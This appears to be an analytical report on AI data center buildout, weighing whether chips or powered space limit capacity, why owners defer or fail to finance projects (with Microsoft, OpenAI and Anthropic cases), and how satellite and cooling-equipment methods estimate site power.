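To find out whether the industry has more chips or more power, an analyst first has to put both in the same units. Epoch AI converts chip sales into the power that a data center would need to run them:

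facility power = number of chips × rated power per chip × 2.5

Rated power is roughly the most a chip can draw continuously. The factor of 2.5 allows for cooling and other overheads. A million B200s would need 1.2 GW for the chips and 3 GW for the whole facility.

Epoch AI estimates that running every chip Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, close to New York State's peak demand of 31 GW.

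Two methods give a rough figure for the end of 2026. The first starts from computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold in a year according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Leading chips also become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains, so power grows more slowly than computing:

30 GW × 2.6 ÷ 1.4 = about 56 GW

The second method uses the rated power of the chips sold. Epoch AI's chip-by-chip estimates put all chips sold through 2024 at about 5.4 GW of rated power, or 13.5 GW of facility power. The facility total reached about 30 GW by the end of 2025, so that year's sales added about 16.5 GW. Quarterly sales doubled from about 1.06 GW of rated power in the third quarter of 2024 to 2.13 GW in the third quarter of 2025. If sales doubled again in 2026, they added about 33 GW of facility power, for a total of 63 GW.

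Together the two methods suggest that the chips sold in 2026 need 26 to 33 GW. Both assume that earlier trends continued, so a lull before Rubin could make the true figure lower.

### Chips compared with energized capacity

No complete public count of energized AI capacity exists for the whole world, so the comparison is better made for the United States. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up there, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Some chips sold in 2026 also won't need power until 2027. If sales double each year, a one-quarter lag between sale and use lowers the year's power needs by about 16%.

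| Power needed for new chips in 2026 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| All chips sold worldwide | 26–33 GW |
| US share, at 72% | 19–24 GW |
| US share, with a one-quarter lag | 16–20 GW |
| The same, with a multiplier of 2 | 13–16 GW |

The last row is there because Epoch AI's own figures differ. The 2.5 figure comes from one type of Nvidia system, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts a data center's total power at roughly twice the rated power of its chips.

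Estimates of new US data center capacity vary just as much. Goldman Sachs' figures from May imply about 13.7 GW for 2026, while Patel expected roughly 20 GW. With a multiplier of 2.5, the United States would lack energized space for 14% to 31% of its new chips if Goldman is right, but would have enough if Patel is right. With a multiplier of 2, even Goldman's figure comes close to what the chips need.

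Other errors could move the result in either direction.

- **Chip counts.** Chip makers don't consistently publish unit sales, so Epoch AI infers most of them from revenue and prices. Its estimates for a given chip and quarter are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 each way. Its count of Blackwell chips through October 2025 was about 15% below Nvidia's own.
- **Other uses of data centers.** Goldman counts data centers of all kinds. Some of the new space will hold ordinary servers, which leaves less for AI.
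- **Actual power use.** Chips often draw less than their rated power, so an owner may be able to fit more of them into a given supply.
- **Replacement.** New chips can take the place of old ones. This can't close a large gap for long, though. All the chips sold before 2024 need only about 3.6 GW, a small amount next to one year of current sales.

Electricity use doesn't settle the matter either. The IEA estimates that the world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use*. That is an average of 55 GW for all kinds of computing. The AI chips sold by the middle of the year would have accounted for roughly 40% of that average if they had all run at full power. A lower share could equally mean that some chips were in storage or that they were installed but lightly used.

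The comparison is precise enough to rule out extreme claims, such as that half of all new chips have no data center to run in. It can't show whether the industry is short of a few gigawatts of power or a few gigawatts' worth of chips.

### Nadella on missing buildings

The dispute over whether chips or power are scarcer became prominent in late 2025. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, appeared on a podcast with his OpenAI counterpart, Sam Altman, and the host asked about the chance of a surplus of computing capacity within two or three years. Nadella replied that Microsoft's biggest problem was power and the ability to finish buildings close to it. "It's not a supply issue of chips", he said, according to TechRadar. He said he lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and other infrastructure already in place.

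Microsoft probably had some chips that it couldn't use when Nadella said this. The fuller quotation in Techzine's *Satya Nadella* is conditional. He said that a company that can't build fast enough "may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory", then called this his problem "today". Many readers took him to mean that Microsoft had a stockpile of idle chips, but he gave no number.

His remarks are good evidence that one very large buyer was short of finished, powered space at that time, but they don't show whether late construction or late electricity caused the shortage. They also don't show that smaller companies could get all the chips they wanted, because suppliers favor customers like Microsoft.

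### Morgan Stanley's one-third shortfall

Morgan Stanley extended the argument to the whole United States in autumn 2026. Bryant reports that its analysts wrote that there were "more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them". They expected US developers to have about a third less electricity through 2028 than they would need to run the chips sold in that period.

The size of this gap depends on Morgan Stanley's forecast of chip sales. Suppose the forecast chips need 90 GW and developers can find only 60 GW, a shortfall of a third. If buyers respond by ordering 20% fewer chips, the need falls to 72 GW and the shortfall to 17%. If they order a third fewer, the shortfall disappears, even though the country has no more power than before.

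Buyers are likely to react this way because most don't want to store expensive chips that will soon be out of date. Bryant draws the same conclusion and warns that investors' expectations for chip sales may be too high. The one-third figure is best read as a sign that power limits could hold down chip sales, not as a forecast that a third of the chips will sit in warehouses.

### Patel's case for chips

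Patel argued the opposite in March 2026. He expected logic wafers and memory to limit growth, followed later in the decade by the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines. It makes about 70 a year and can't quickly make many more. One gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 2 million passes through them, or roughly a year's work for 3.5 machines. By Patel's figures, about 700 machines will exist by 2030, enough for 200 GW of AI chips a year if they made nothing else.

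He thinks power is easier to find because there are so many ways to generate it. Developers can use aircraft-type turbines, ship engines, fuel cells or solar panels with batteries, and they can get more out of the existing grid. Factory-built modules can also ease the labor shortage.

Ostrovsky (2026) supports this in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, arguing that electricity is cheap compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can usually afford to pay extra for power. For example, xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. Ostrovsky also cites an estimate that data centers could free 76 GW of grid capacity by cutting their yearly electricity use by 0.25%, with the cuts made at peak times.

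The difficulty is scale, because adding 20 GW in a year would take about 143 projects the size of xAI's, all competing for turbines, electricians and permits. At Project Jupiter, money did not get the pipeline approved. Ostrovsky concedes that data centers would already be cutting their power use at peak times if it were easy.

Patel and Nadella disagree less than they seem to, because Patel also describes power and data centers as the main bottleneck of 2024 and 2025, when Nadella was speaking. Patel disagrees more with Morgan Stanley about 2026 to 2028, but his prediction is about world chip output and Morgan Stanley's is about US power. Both could be right if factories make fewer chips than buyers want and the United States still can't power its share of them.

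### What prices show

Under the price test, if chips are the tighter limit, they should be expensive and powered sites should be available. If power is tighter, powered sites should be expensive and the stock of uninstalled chips should be growing.

Chip rental prices rose in early 2026, even though chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age. The H100 had been on sale since 2022, yet Patel knew of AI developers that had agreed to pay as much as $2.40 an hour for it on contracts of two to three years. He estimated that an H100 costs its owner about $1.40 an hour over five years, so the top price left a margin of about $1.00, or 42%. By October, Bryant was calling the rates SpaceX charged for computing capacity "astronomical".

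The rent for an H100 covers a chip that is already installed and powered, so it rises when either chips or powered buildings are scarce. High rents therefore don't prove a chip shortage, though many people read them that way, and they don't show whether Patel or Morgan Stanley is right. They do show that customers want more computing than they can get, which makes weak demand an unlikely explanation for delays across the industry.

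Chip inventories would be a better test, but the public figures are too coarse. The inventories that Nvidia and AMD report include raw materials and half-finished products, which grow with production. Buyers rarely disclose how many chips they have in storage. Amazon usually buys a few months ahead, which suggests that large stockpiles are uncommon, though an unexpectedly late building can still leave a company holding chips for a while.

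Prices for powered sites would complete the test, but many deals for these sites are private. Indirect evidence suggests that power is scarce. Caterpillar and Bloom Energy have growing order backlogs for on-site generation, and Bryant reports that some top electricians earn $750,000. Oracle's costly use of trucked gas is another sign. Yet memory makers are also sold out, and their customers are offering to build factories for them.

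Neither side wins clearly on this evidence. Chips and powered space both appear to be scarce, and the industry can use only as much as the scarcer one allows:

new computing capacity = lesser of (chips, energized space)

Suppose that the chips available in a year need 20 GW and there is 18 GW of energized space. Power is the limit, but another 5 GW of space would add only 2 GW of computing, because the chips would then run out. When the two are this close, the limit can change from one quarter to the next. Morgan Stanley's warning is more recent than Patel's and fits the low estimates of new US capacity, so power and buildings look slightly more limiting than chips in the United States in late 2026, though the margin of error is too wide for much confidence.

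### Checking power forecasts against chip output

Chip output can also show that forecasts of electricity demand are unrealistic. In 2025 the consultancy London Economics compared US demand forecasts with expected global chip output and concluded that the forecasts assumed an implausibly large share of the chips would go to the United States. If there aren't enough chips to use the forecast power, some planned data centers will never need their share of it.

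The same check works on more recent figures. Ostrovsky estimates that US AI data centers could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if current trends continue. That is a little over half of the 183 GW for which developers had already signed utility agreements by August 2026. Developers were still seeking power for roughly 600 GW of projects. Making enough chips to fill those projects would take three years of output from every advanced lithography machine that Patel expects to exist in 2030, leaving none for phones or PCs.

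The check depends on the US share of the world's chips, which export rules can change. It also depends on how fast chip output grows, and a small difference in the growth rate has a large effect by 2030. It works best as an upper limit on the total, and it can't identify which projects will fail.

### From the industry to a single site

An industry-wide chip shortage does not prove that a particular campus is delayed by a lack of chips. Suppose that an industry consists of ten campuses of 1 GW each, nine of which have power, and that suppliers have made enough chips for eight. Chips limit the industry's total capacity, because chips for one more campus would add 1 GW, while another gigawatt of power would add nothing. But the tenth campus cannot run because it has no power.

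The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If Morgan Stanley is right about the United States, a neocloud that has a live grid connection but no reserved chips can still be waiting for servers.

Supply conditions across the industry are useful mainly for a first estimate of the cause when little is known about a site. If memory is scarce everywhere, a claim that the servers are late is easier to believe. Details of the project should carry more weight, such as whether the power is on, whether the owner had reserved chips and whether the supplier has changed the delivery date.

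## What shows that the owner chose to wait or could not pay?

A campus that has live power, permits and a supply of chips can still stay closed because the owner has decided to wait or has run out of money. Usually, an owner who chose to wait keeps spending at other sites, while one who can't pay keeps looking for lenders, partners or tenants.

### Deferral, financing limit and cancellation

A discretionary deferral is one in which the owner chooses to wait. An owner under a financing limit would build on schedule if it could raise the money on workable terms. A cancellation means the owner has given up the project, for any reason.

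"Workable terms" needs a benchmark, because many projects can find a loan at some interest rate. Suppose an owner would borrow $1 billion for a building that would earn $100 million a year after operating costs. After interest, the owner would keep $20 million a year at 8% but lose $20 million a year at 12%. If the owner's only offer is 12% and similar builders can borrow at 8%, the owner faces a financing limit. But if the building would earn only $60 million a year, it would lose money at either rate, and the problem is a weak project rather than financing.

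| | Deferral | Financing limit | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power rights | The owner keeps paying for them | The owner tries to keep them but may sell some to raise cash | The owner sells them or lets them lapse |
| Equipment on order | The owner moves the delivery dates or uses the equipment elsewhere | The owner misses deposits or payments | The owner cancels the orders or sells its place in the queue |
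| Spending at other sites | Usually continues | Usually falls too | May continue |
| Talks with lenders and partners | Few | Continue, even on poor terms | End |
| What would restart the work | Better prospects or a settled design | A loan, an investor or a stronger tenant | A new owner |

### Why a profitable project can wait

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, shows that the rule often taught in business schools, to build whenever a project is worth more than it costs, fails when the company can't recover its money but can postpone the decision.

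In his example, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal odds. The interest rate is 10%. A factory built today is worth $1,100, which is $300 more than it costs.

The company could instead wait a year and build only if the price rises. The factory would then be worth $1,650. Since there is a 50% chance of that, the expected profit in today's money is:

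½ × ($1,650 − $800) ÷ 1.1 = $386

Waiting is worth $86 more than building now, because the company avoids owning an $800 factory that is worth only $550. But waiting also loses a year of sales, so the company should build at once if the factory costs less than $642.

The expected price next year is still $100. A company can therefore have good reason to wait even if it doesn't expect demand to fall. Pindyck uses this reasoning to explain why oil companies in the mid-1980s paid more than ever for land with oil while spending less on developing it. An AI company could likewise keep buying land and power rights while it slows construction.

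### The formula

McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, derived a general rule for a project whose value changes unpredictably all the time. The owner should build only when:

V ≥ I × b/(b − 1)

Here *V* is the present value of the finished project's expected earnings, and *I* is the cost of building it, which the owner can't recover. The number *b* is always greater than 1. In Pindyck's version, it is:

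b = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √( [(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ² )

- ***r*** is the yearly risk-free interest rate.
- ***δ*** (delta) is the yearly loss from waiting, as a share of the project's value. It can include missed income and ground lost to competitors.
- ***σ*** (sigma) is the volatility, or the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in the project's value.

An owner who waits for a project to be worth more before investing will earn a larger profit, but later. *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* (Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal, 1997) uses a number, *b*, to measure how much that delay reduces the profit's present value. If the owner raises its target value by 1%, a dollar received on reaching the target is worth about *b*% less today. When *b* is large, the owner should therefore accept a smaller profit instead of waiting longer.

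With an interest rate of 4%, a 4% yearly loss from waiting and 20% volatility, *r* − *δ* is zero and *σ*² is 0.04:

b = 0.5 + √(0.25 + 0.08/0.04) = 0.5 + 1.5 = 2

The multiple is 2/(2 − 1) = 2, so the owner builds only once the project is worth twice its cost. The other rows below use the same interest rate.

| Yearly loss from waiting | Volatility | b | Value needed, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
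| 4% | 20% | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 4% | 40% | 1.37 | 3.7 |
| 20% | 20% | 9.22 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 40% | 3.16 | 1.5 |

Suppose a campus would cost $10 billion and be worth $13 billion when finished. If waiting costs 4% a year and volatility is 20%, the owner should wait until the finished campus would be worth $20 billion. If waiting costs 20% a year, that threshold falls to about $11.2 billion and the owner should build now. If waiting still costs 20% but volatility is 40%, the threshold rises to about $14.6 billion and the owner should wait.

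Waiting is expensive when computing capacity is scarce, so an owner with customers ready to pay top rents needs a strong reason to delay. Dylan Patel estimates that the highest H100 rents in early 2026 left owners about $1.00 per chip-hour after costs. At that margin, a campus with 100,000 chips would forgo about $876 million in profit by waiting a year. Its 131 MW would cost about $5 billion at $38 billion per gigawatt, so the lost profit is about 18% of the campus's cost and a somewhat smaller share of its value.

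### What the formula leaves out

In the basic model, the owner pays and immediately receives a finished project. A related model in Pindyck's *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm* (1986) also assumes that equipment never wears out. A real data center takes 18 to 36 months to build, and its chips lose value within a few years. An owner who waits until demand is certain may open too late to profit from that demand.

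The opportunity to build never expires in the model either. In practice, a grid reservation can lapse or a customer can sign with someone else. An earlier version by McDonald and Siegel (1982) includes the risk of suddenly losing the whole opportunity. In their basic case, a greater risk lowers the threshold for building, so an owner with an impatient customer should build sooner.

The formula also assumes that a project's value doesn't tend to return to a normal level. If it does, and a shortage has temporarily pushed the value unusually high, the owner has less to gain by waiting for it to rise further.

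Owners can also usually build in stages, paying for the land and buildings, which make up about a third of the total cost, and postponing the servers. A rational decision to wait may therefore leave a finished building with empty halls, which looks like a chip shortage.

Outsiders can't measure an owner's expected profit or volatility accurately enough to calculate its threshold. The formula shows that waiting can be sensible, but it can't establish that a particular owner chose to wait.

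### What the owner does

The most obvious sign that the owner chose to wait is that work stops even though the project has secured power and permits. This rules out two common causes of delay, but a shortage of money or workers, late chips or a redesign could still explain it. The power also has to be available on the planned date. If it is late, the owner may only be slowing work to match.

A lapsed lease is harder to interpret. A tenant may drop a lease before signing it because it has too much capacity or because it found a better site. The developer often keeps the site and can offer it to another tenant, so the project may continue after a tenant cancels.

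Selling equipment slots, which are places in a manufacturer's production queue, makes an early restart unlikely. A developer that gives up its turbine slot may have to wait four to seven years for another. Owners may sell slots because they chose to wait or because they are short of cash, so a sale is better evidence of when a project might restart than of why it was delayed.

If a company lowers its spending guidance for many regions at once, a local cause is unlikely, because a problem at one substation can't delay projects in Texas, Britain and Japan. A chip shortage can lower spending in all of those places, since servers make up most of the cost of a data center, so the analyst also needs to check whether the company has cut its construction budget.

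A company that keeps spending heavily at other sites probably isn't short of money. It may prefer the other sites because they will have power sooner or suit newer chips. In that case it has moved the capacity, and total computing capacity may hardly change.

A pause can also be part of ordinary growth. In Pindyck's 1986 model, a company adds capacity in spurts, building when demand passes its previous peak and stopping in between.

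### Microsoft's lease exits in 2025

In February 2025 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled US leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts". They also said the company was moving some planned foreign spending to the United States, according to Fortune (2025). A month later they estimated Microsoft's withdrawals in the United States and Europe at 2 GW over six months.

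Reports differ on what the larger figure, 2 GW, covers. Bisnow's *Microsoft Canceling Data Center Leases, Walking Away From Deals, Analysts Say* describes it as pending leases that Microsoft declined to complete, and mentions cancelled and deferred existing leases separately. Reuters' *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* counts both groups in the total. On Bisnow's reading, Microsoft had never committed to take most of the 2 GW.

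TD Cowen's two reasons were that Microsoft had decided not to support additional training work for OpenAI and that it had more capacity than its demand forecast required. Microsoft said it might "strategically pace or adjust" its infrastructure in some areas but would keep growing in all regions. It also said its plan to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that fiscal year was on track.

An $80 billion budget makes a financing limit very unlikely, and one local grid problem can't explain withdrawals on two continents, so the evidence suggests that the company chose to withdraw. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can grow in every region and still have reserved too much capacity.

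According to The Decoder's *Microsoft downshifts on data centers*, SemiAnalysis found that Microsoft had signed binding preliminary agreements for more than 5 GW, due between 2025 and 2028. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Barkin (2025), in *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze*, also identified a 1.5 GW slowdown in the data centers Microsoft was building for itself. They had told clients about the lease exits in December 2024, two months before they made headlines.

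Oracle and CoreWeave gained business when Microsoft retreated, so the industry lost less capacity than Microsoft gave up. For example, if Microsoft gives up 2 GW and competitors take 1.5 GW of it, the industry loses 0.5 GW.

In November 2025, Nadella said that Microsoft lacked powered buildings. The projects that Microsoft stopped early that year may have contributed, because those buildings were unlikely to be ready by autumn. Part of what looked like a construction or power shortage may therefore have started as a decision to wait.

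### The pause in Wisconsin

Microsoft also paused early work on a 900-acre expansion of its Fairwater campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. In January 2025 it told WPR, the state's public radio network, that it wanted to "evaluate scope and recent changes in technology" and consider the effect on its designs. Work restarted and then stopped again. WPR's *Microsoft pauses construction on parts of Mount Pleasant site again* reports that Microsoft didn't explain the second pause but said the first phase was "fully on track".

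TD Cowen thought Microsoft might have too much capacity. The village gave the same account as Microsoft, saying that the pause was for new designs and that it didn't expect the overall scope to change, according to FOX6 News' *Microsoft in Wisconsin; some national data center plans canceled, raising questions*.

Microsoft had little to lose by waiting under its agreement with the village. The 2023 contract gave it until July 2030 to start a second phase, and the first phase alone would meet its promise to invest $3.3 billion by the end of 2026. An owner in that position, with five years left, has good reason to wait for a better design or clearer demand.

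Microsoft's first data center in Mount Pleasant began bringing equipment online in April 2026 and was fully operational by June, according to *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More* (Lehr, 2026). That met Microsoft's target of opening it in 2026. A second one was under construction next door and due to be finished by 2028.

In January 2026, the village had also approved site plans for a further expansion. Lehr reports that the plans allowed up to 15 more data centers, while Casey (2026), in *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant*, reports nine. In October, Microsoft cut the number of planned data centers from nine to seven but increased the total floor space from 5.2 million to 5.8 million square feet (about 12%). It said the changes would allow faster development and "in no way reflect a reduction in our ambition".

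The plan has two fewer buildings but more floor area, which doesn't support reading the change as a retreat. Although the village lowered its estimate of the site's taxable value from about $10 million to $7.7 million an acre, its spokesman attributed this to more cautious assumptions by planners.

The later plans support Microsoft's claim that it was redesigning the site. They don't rule out excess capacity as another reason, especially since Microsoft was leaving leases elsewhere at the same time. The expansion also remains uncertain. In October, Microsoft promised updates before "any vertical construction", which implies that it had not started putting up buildings on that land.

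### OpenAI's decision not to expand at Abilene

In March 2026 OpenAI dropped a planned expansion of its Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. The expansion would have added 600 MW, according to Argus' *Stargate stall shows ERCOT's planning problem* (2026). It was separate from the eight buildings already complete or under construction for OpenAI and Oracle.

OpenAI's head of computing infrastructure, Sachin Katti, said that the company "chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". It had more than half a dozen other US sites under development. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026), however, reported that the negotiations dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* suggested that OpenAI wanted sites for newer chips.

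Gardizy reported for The Information that OpenAI had declined the expansion several weeks before the news broke. Oracle had planned to continue with a different AI customer, then decided against it. Gardizy rejected the idea that demand for computing was cooling.

Later events support that view. Meta considered leasing the site, and three weeks after Bloomberg's report, the developer Crusoe announced that Microsoft would take it. *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Crusoe planned two buildings and a 900 MW on-site power plant. The campus would grow to about 2.1 GW, more than under OpenAI's plan.

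The site evidently could attract a customer and a plan for power, so the problem was with the first customer or the terms of the deal. OpenAI's spending at other sites suggests that it chose to build elsewhere. Bloomberg's account is also consistent with a financing problem, because Microsoft might easily finance a deal that OpenAI and Oracle struggled to finance. In either case, it would be a mistake to record the expansion as 600 MW of lost capacity.

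### Britain and Norway

MEED reports that OpenAI and its partners also halted planned data centers in Britain and Norway. It interprets this as a shift from building everywhere to building fewer projects in phases, but it includes no explanation from the companies for either halt.

Halted projects in two countries with separate power systems are unlikely to share a local grid problem. A change in OpenAI's overall plans is a better explanation, but OpenAI may have changed them because it preferred other sites or because it was short of money. The halts alone don't show which reason applies or whether OpenAI intends to return.

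### Microsoft and G42 in Kenya

Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, planned a $1 billion geothermal-powered data center in Kenya. MEED reports that the project stalled in May 2026 after talks over capacity payments broke down, and that the companies may scale it back. The companies wanted the Kenyan government to guarantee these payments, which are fixed fees for reserved capacity, owed whether or not the customer uses it.

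Microsoft could have paid for the whole project with a little over 1% of its $80 billion budget for fiscal 2025, so it probably didn't lack the money. More likely, the two companies were unwilling to build without a guaranteed customer. In the formula, a guaranteed customer would have raised the project's expected value and reduced its volatility. Without one, the value may have fallen below the threshold.

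The same failed talks could have left a small developer unable to finance the project, because its bank might have required the guarantee before lending. A missing customer can therefore lead a rich company to wait and prevent a poorer one from building.

### Anthropic's $50 billion of debt

The largest AI developers could still borrow heavily in 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing data centers and chips for Anthropic. The company had announced a $50 billion program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors arranged much of the debt before that revenue rose sharply.

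About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems. A company set up for the deal borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. It repays the lenders from the lease payments. If Anthropic stops paying, Google's chip partner Broadcom covers most of the remaining loss on part of the debt.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
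|---|---|---|---|
| A1, repaid before B | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2, repaid before B | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The A2 and B rates differ by 2.75 percentage points, which would be $660 million a year on $24 billion. Broadcom's promise saves at most that much on the A2 debt, because those lenders also accept a lower rate in return for being repaid first.

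Another $15.2 billion is for data centers at five sites with a total of 1.43 GW of IT power. The neocloud Fluidstack rents the buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic, while Google covers some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with Google's support, the debt for the Lake Mariner site has a 7.75% interest rate. Epoch AI thinks the rate partly reflects the risk of construction delays.

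Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the main limit on leading AI developers' growth in the near term. The $4.5 billion lent without Broadcom's support is some evidence for this, because those investors accepted more of the risk that Anthropic might not pay.

The case is weaker evidence about other companies. Anthropic's annualized revenue was above $47 billion by May 2026, and two much larger companies had a commercial interest in supporting its debt. Epoch AI also studied deals that succeeded. A builder without a well-known tenant or a supplier willing to share the risk could find financing much harder to get.

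Lenders release the TPU funds in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so borrowing slows if the racks are late. An outsider might then wrongly blame the lenders for the delay.

### Smaller builders in autumn 2026

Smaller companies' ability to borrow often depends on having a contract with a financially strong customer. In a sponsored article in The Information, a CoreWeave executive said lenders would always finance buildings for customers with investment-grade credit. The chief financial officer of Lambda, another neocloud, said lenders worried that chips would lose value quickly and that demand came from only a few large companies. Both want to raise money, which is a reason to be cautious about their optimism on demand, but their account of what lenders ask for is plausible.

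Losing such a customer can therefore turn another problem into a financing limit. In October 2026, *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* (Collins, 2026) attributed Microsoft's exit from Nscale's Loughton project to concerns about power supply, though Microsoft was also reviewing its neocloud projects that year. Microsoft was the only customer Nscale had publicly announced there. *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) warned that the exit could threaten Nscale's plan to go public. If Nscale then struggled to pay for construction, the shortage of money would be real, but concerns about power might have caused it.

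Credit also became more expensive or less reliable for some much larger companies. The investor Tunguz reports that the rating agency S&P cut Oracle to one notch above junk and named Oracle's dependence on OpenAI as a central risk. The price of insuring Nvidia's debt against default doubled within a month to a record 0.82% of the insured amount per year, after reports that Nvidia would guarantee $250 billion of OpenAI's data center leases.

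These figures suggest that financial strain could spread to smaller builders, though they don't show what those builders pay to borrow. If Oracle lost its investment-grade rating, a developer with Oracle as its tenant might have to pay more for a loan, even if its own site had power and was on schedule.

More expensive credit would probably delay individual sites more than it would reduce total capacity, because richer companies can take over good sites, as Microsoft did at Abilene. The sites most likely to stay unfinished are those with neither a strong tenant nor a scarce asset, such as a live power connection, to attract a buyer.

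## What can outsiders see, and can a company's explanation be trusted?

Outsiders can usually tell what stage a data center has reached, but they often depend on the company to learn why it is late. Satellite images and public records show the building, the cooling and the power supply fairly well. They show much less about chips and money, and almost nothing about a private decision to wait.

### Satellite images

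Most satellite images are daylight photographs. The free ones from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels 10 meters wide, enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with pixels of about 30 centimeters. A recent commercial image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

Satellite images are best at showing that construction is behind schedule. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its developer, Khazna. In October 2024 Khazna announced that it had broken ground and would open the site by the third quarter of 2025. An image from the previous day shows disturbed earth, so work had begun. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the steel structures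 were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August.

Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". It also moved completion of the first phase to December 2026 in its April announcement, which fits the images much better. So the company gave a more realistic opening date while still exaggerating its progress.

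Images also show substations and gas turbines, so they can reveal that power equipment is missing. They can't show whether a finished substation is live, whether a building has chips inside, why work stopped or who stopped it. Epoch AI could see that Microsoft had paused the second phase of its Fairwater campus in January 2025, but the site would have looked the same whether Microsoft was waiting for a new design or had too much capacity.

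### Thermal images

Running computers give off heat, so outsiders can use a thermal camera to tell a working data hall from an idle one. This is the closest they can get to detecting missing chips. In March 2026, SatVu launched HotSat-2, a thermal satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists expects thermal satellite images to show heat from roofs, chillers and substations, but nobody has yet established how well this works for data centers.

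Drones can get closer to a site than satellites can. SynMax flies one or two thermal drone missions a week to check its satellite data, according to its *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem*. Clients can suggest sites for these flights.

A data hall that looks cold in a thermal image could lack power, chips or a customer, or it could have failed its tests. A warm substation next to it would suggest that power had arrived, which leaves the other three explanations. The image still can't show whether the supplier is late with the chips or the owner chose to postpone them.

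### How Epoch AI estimates power

Epoch AI estimates a site's IT power mainly from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat. The method has five steps.

1. Find the site through news, company statements or other databases, and confirm it in satellite images. Outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation distinguish a data center from a warehouse.
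2. Identify the type of cooling. Cooling towers have a few large fans, while air-cooled chillers have many small ones.
3. Count the units and fans, measure them, and estimate the capacity of each unit with a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products.
4. Convert the total cooling capacity into IT power and facility power.
5. Compare the result with permits, chip counts and company statements.

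The fourth step starts with IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that the cooling system also removes from power supplies and lighting. It lies between 1 and the peak PUE. Epoch AI then multiplies IT power by the peak PUE to get facility power.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide. The model gives each tower a capacity of about 30 MW, for a total of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons per minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling:

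144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = about 212 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. At Google's default peak PUE of 1.2, the building's IT power must be between 175 and 210 MW. If the cooling overhead is 1.1, its IT power is about 191 MW and its facility power about 230 MW.

### How large the errors are

Omaha is one of only two cases in which Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, and the model's estimates were nearly perfect in both. The model's results were 77% to 118% of the other figures Epoch AI had for comparison, such as estimates based on the number of chips. This is a weaker test than it seems, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data.

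Equipment specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the units. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. It says its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time, which gives a range of 136 to 267 MW for a building estimated at 191 MW.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI first analyzed Fairwater, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious outdoor fans, so the cooling model doesn't work for them.

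### Checking against chips and permits

If a company discloses its chips, Epoch AI can estimate IT power a second way:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Suppose a company says a building holds 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, whose servers use about 1,830 watts per chip. The building would then need about 209 MW of IT power. A cooling estimate of 190 MW would be consistent with that. An estimate of 80 MW would suggest the company had overstated the number of chips or hadn't yet installed all of the cooling.

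Companies often keep their chip numbers secret. When they do, Epoch AI calculates the number of chips from the IT power. This gives the number the building could support, which is the same whether or not any servers have been installed, so it can't reveal a chip shortage.

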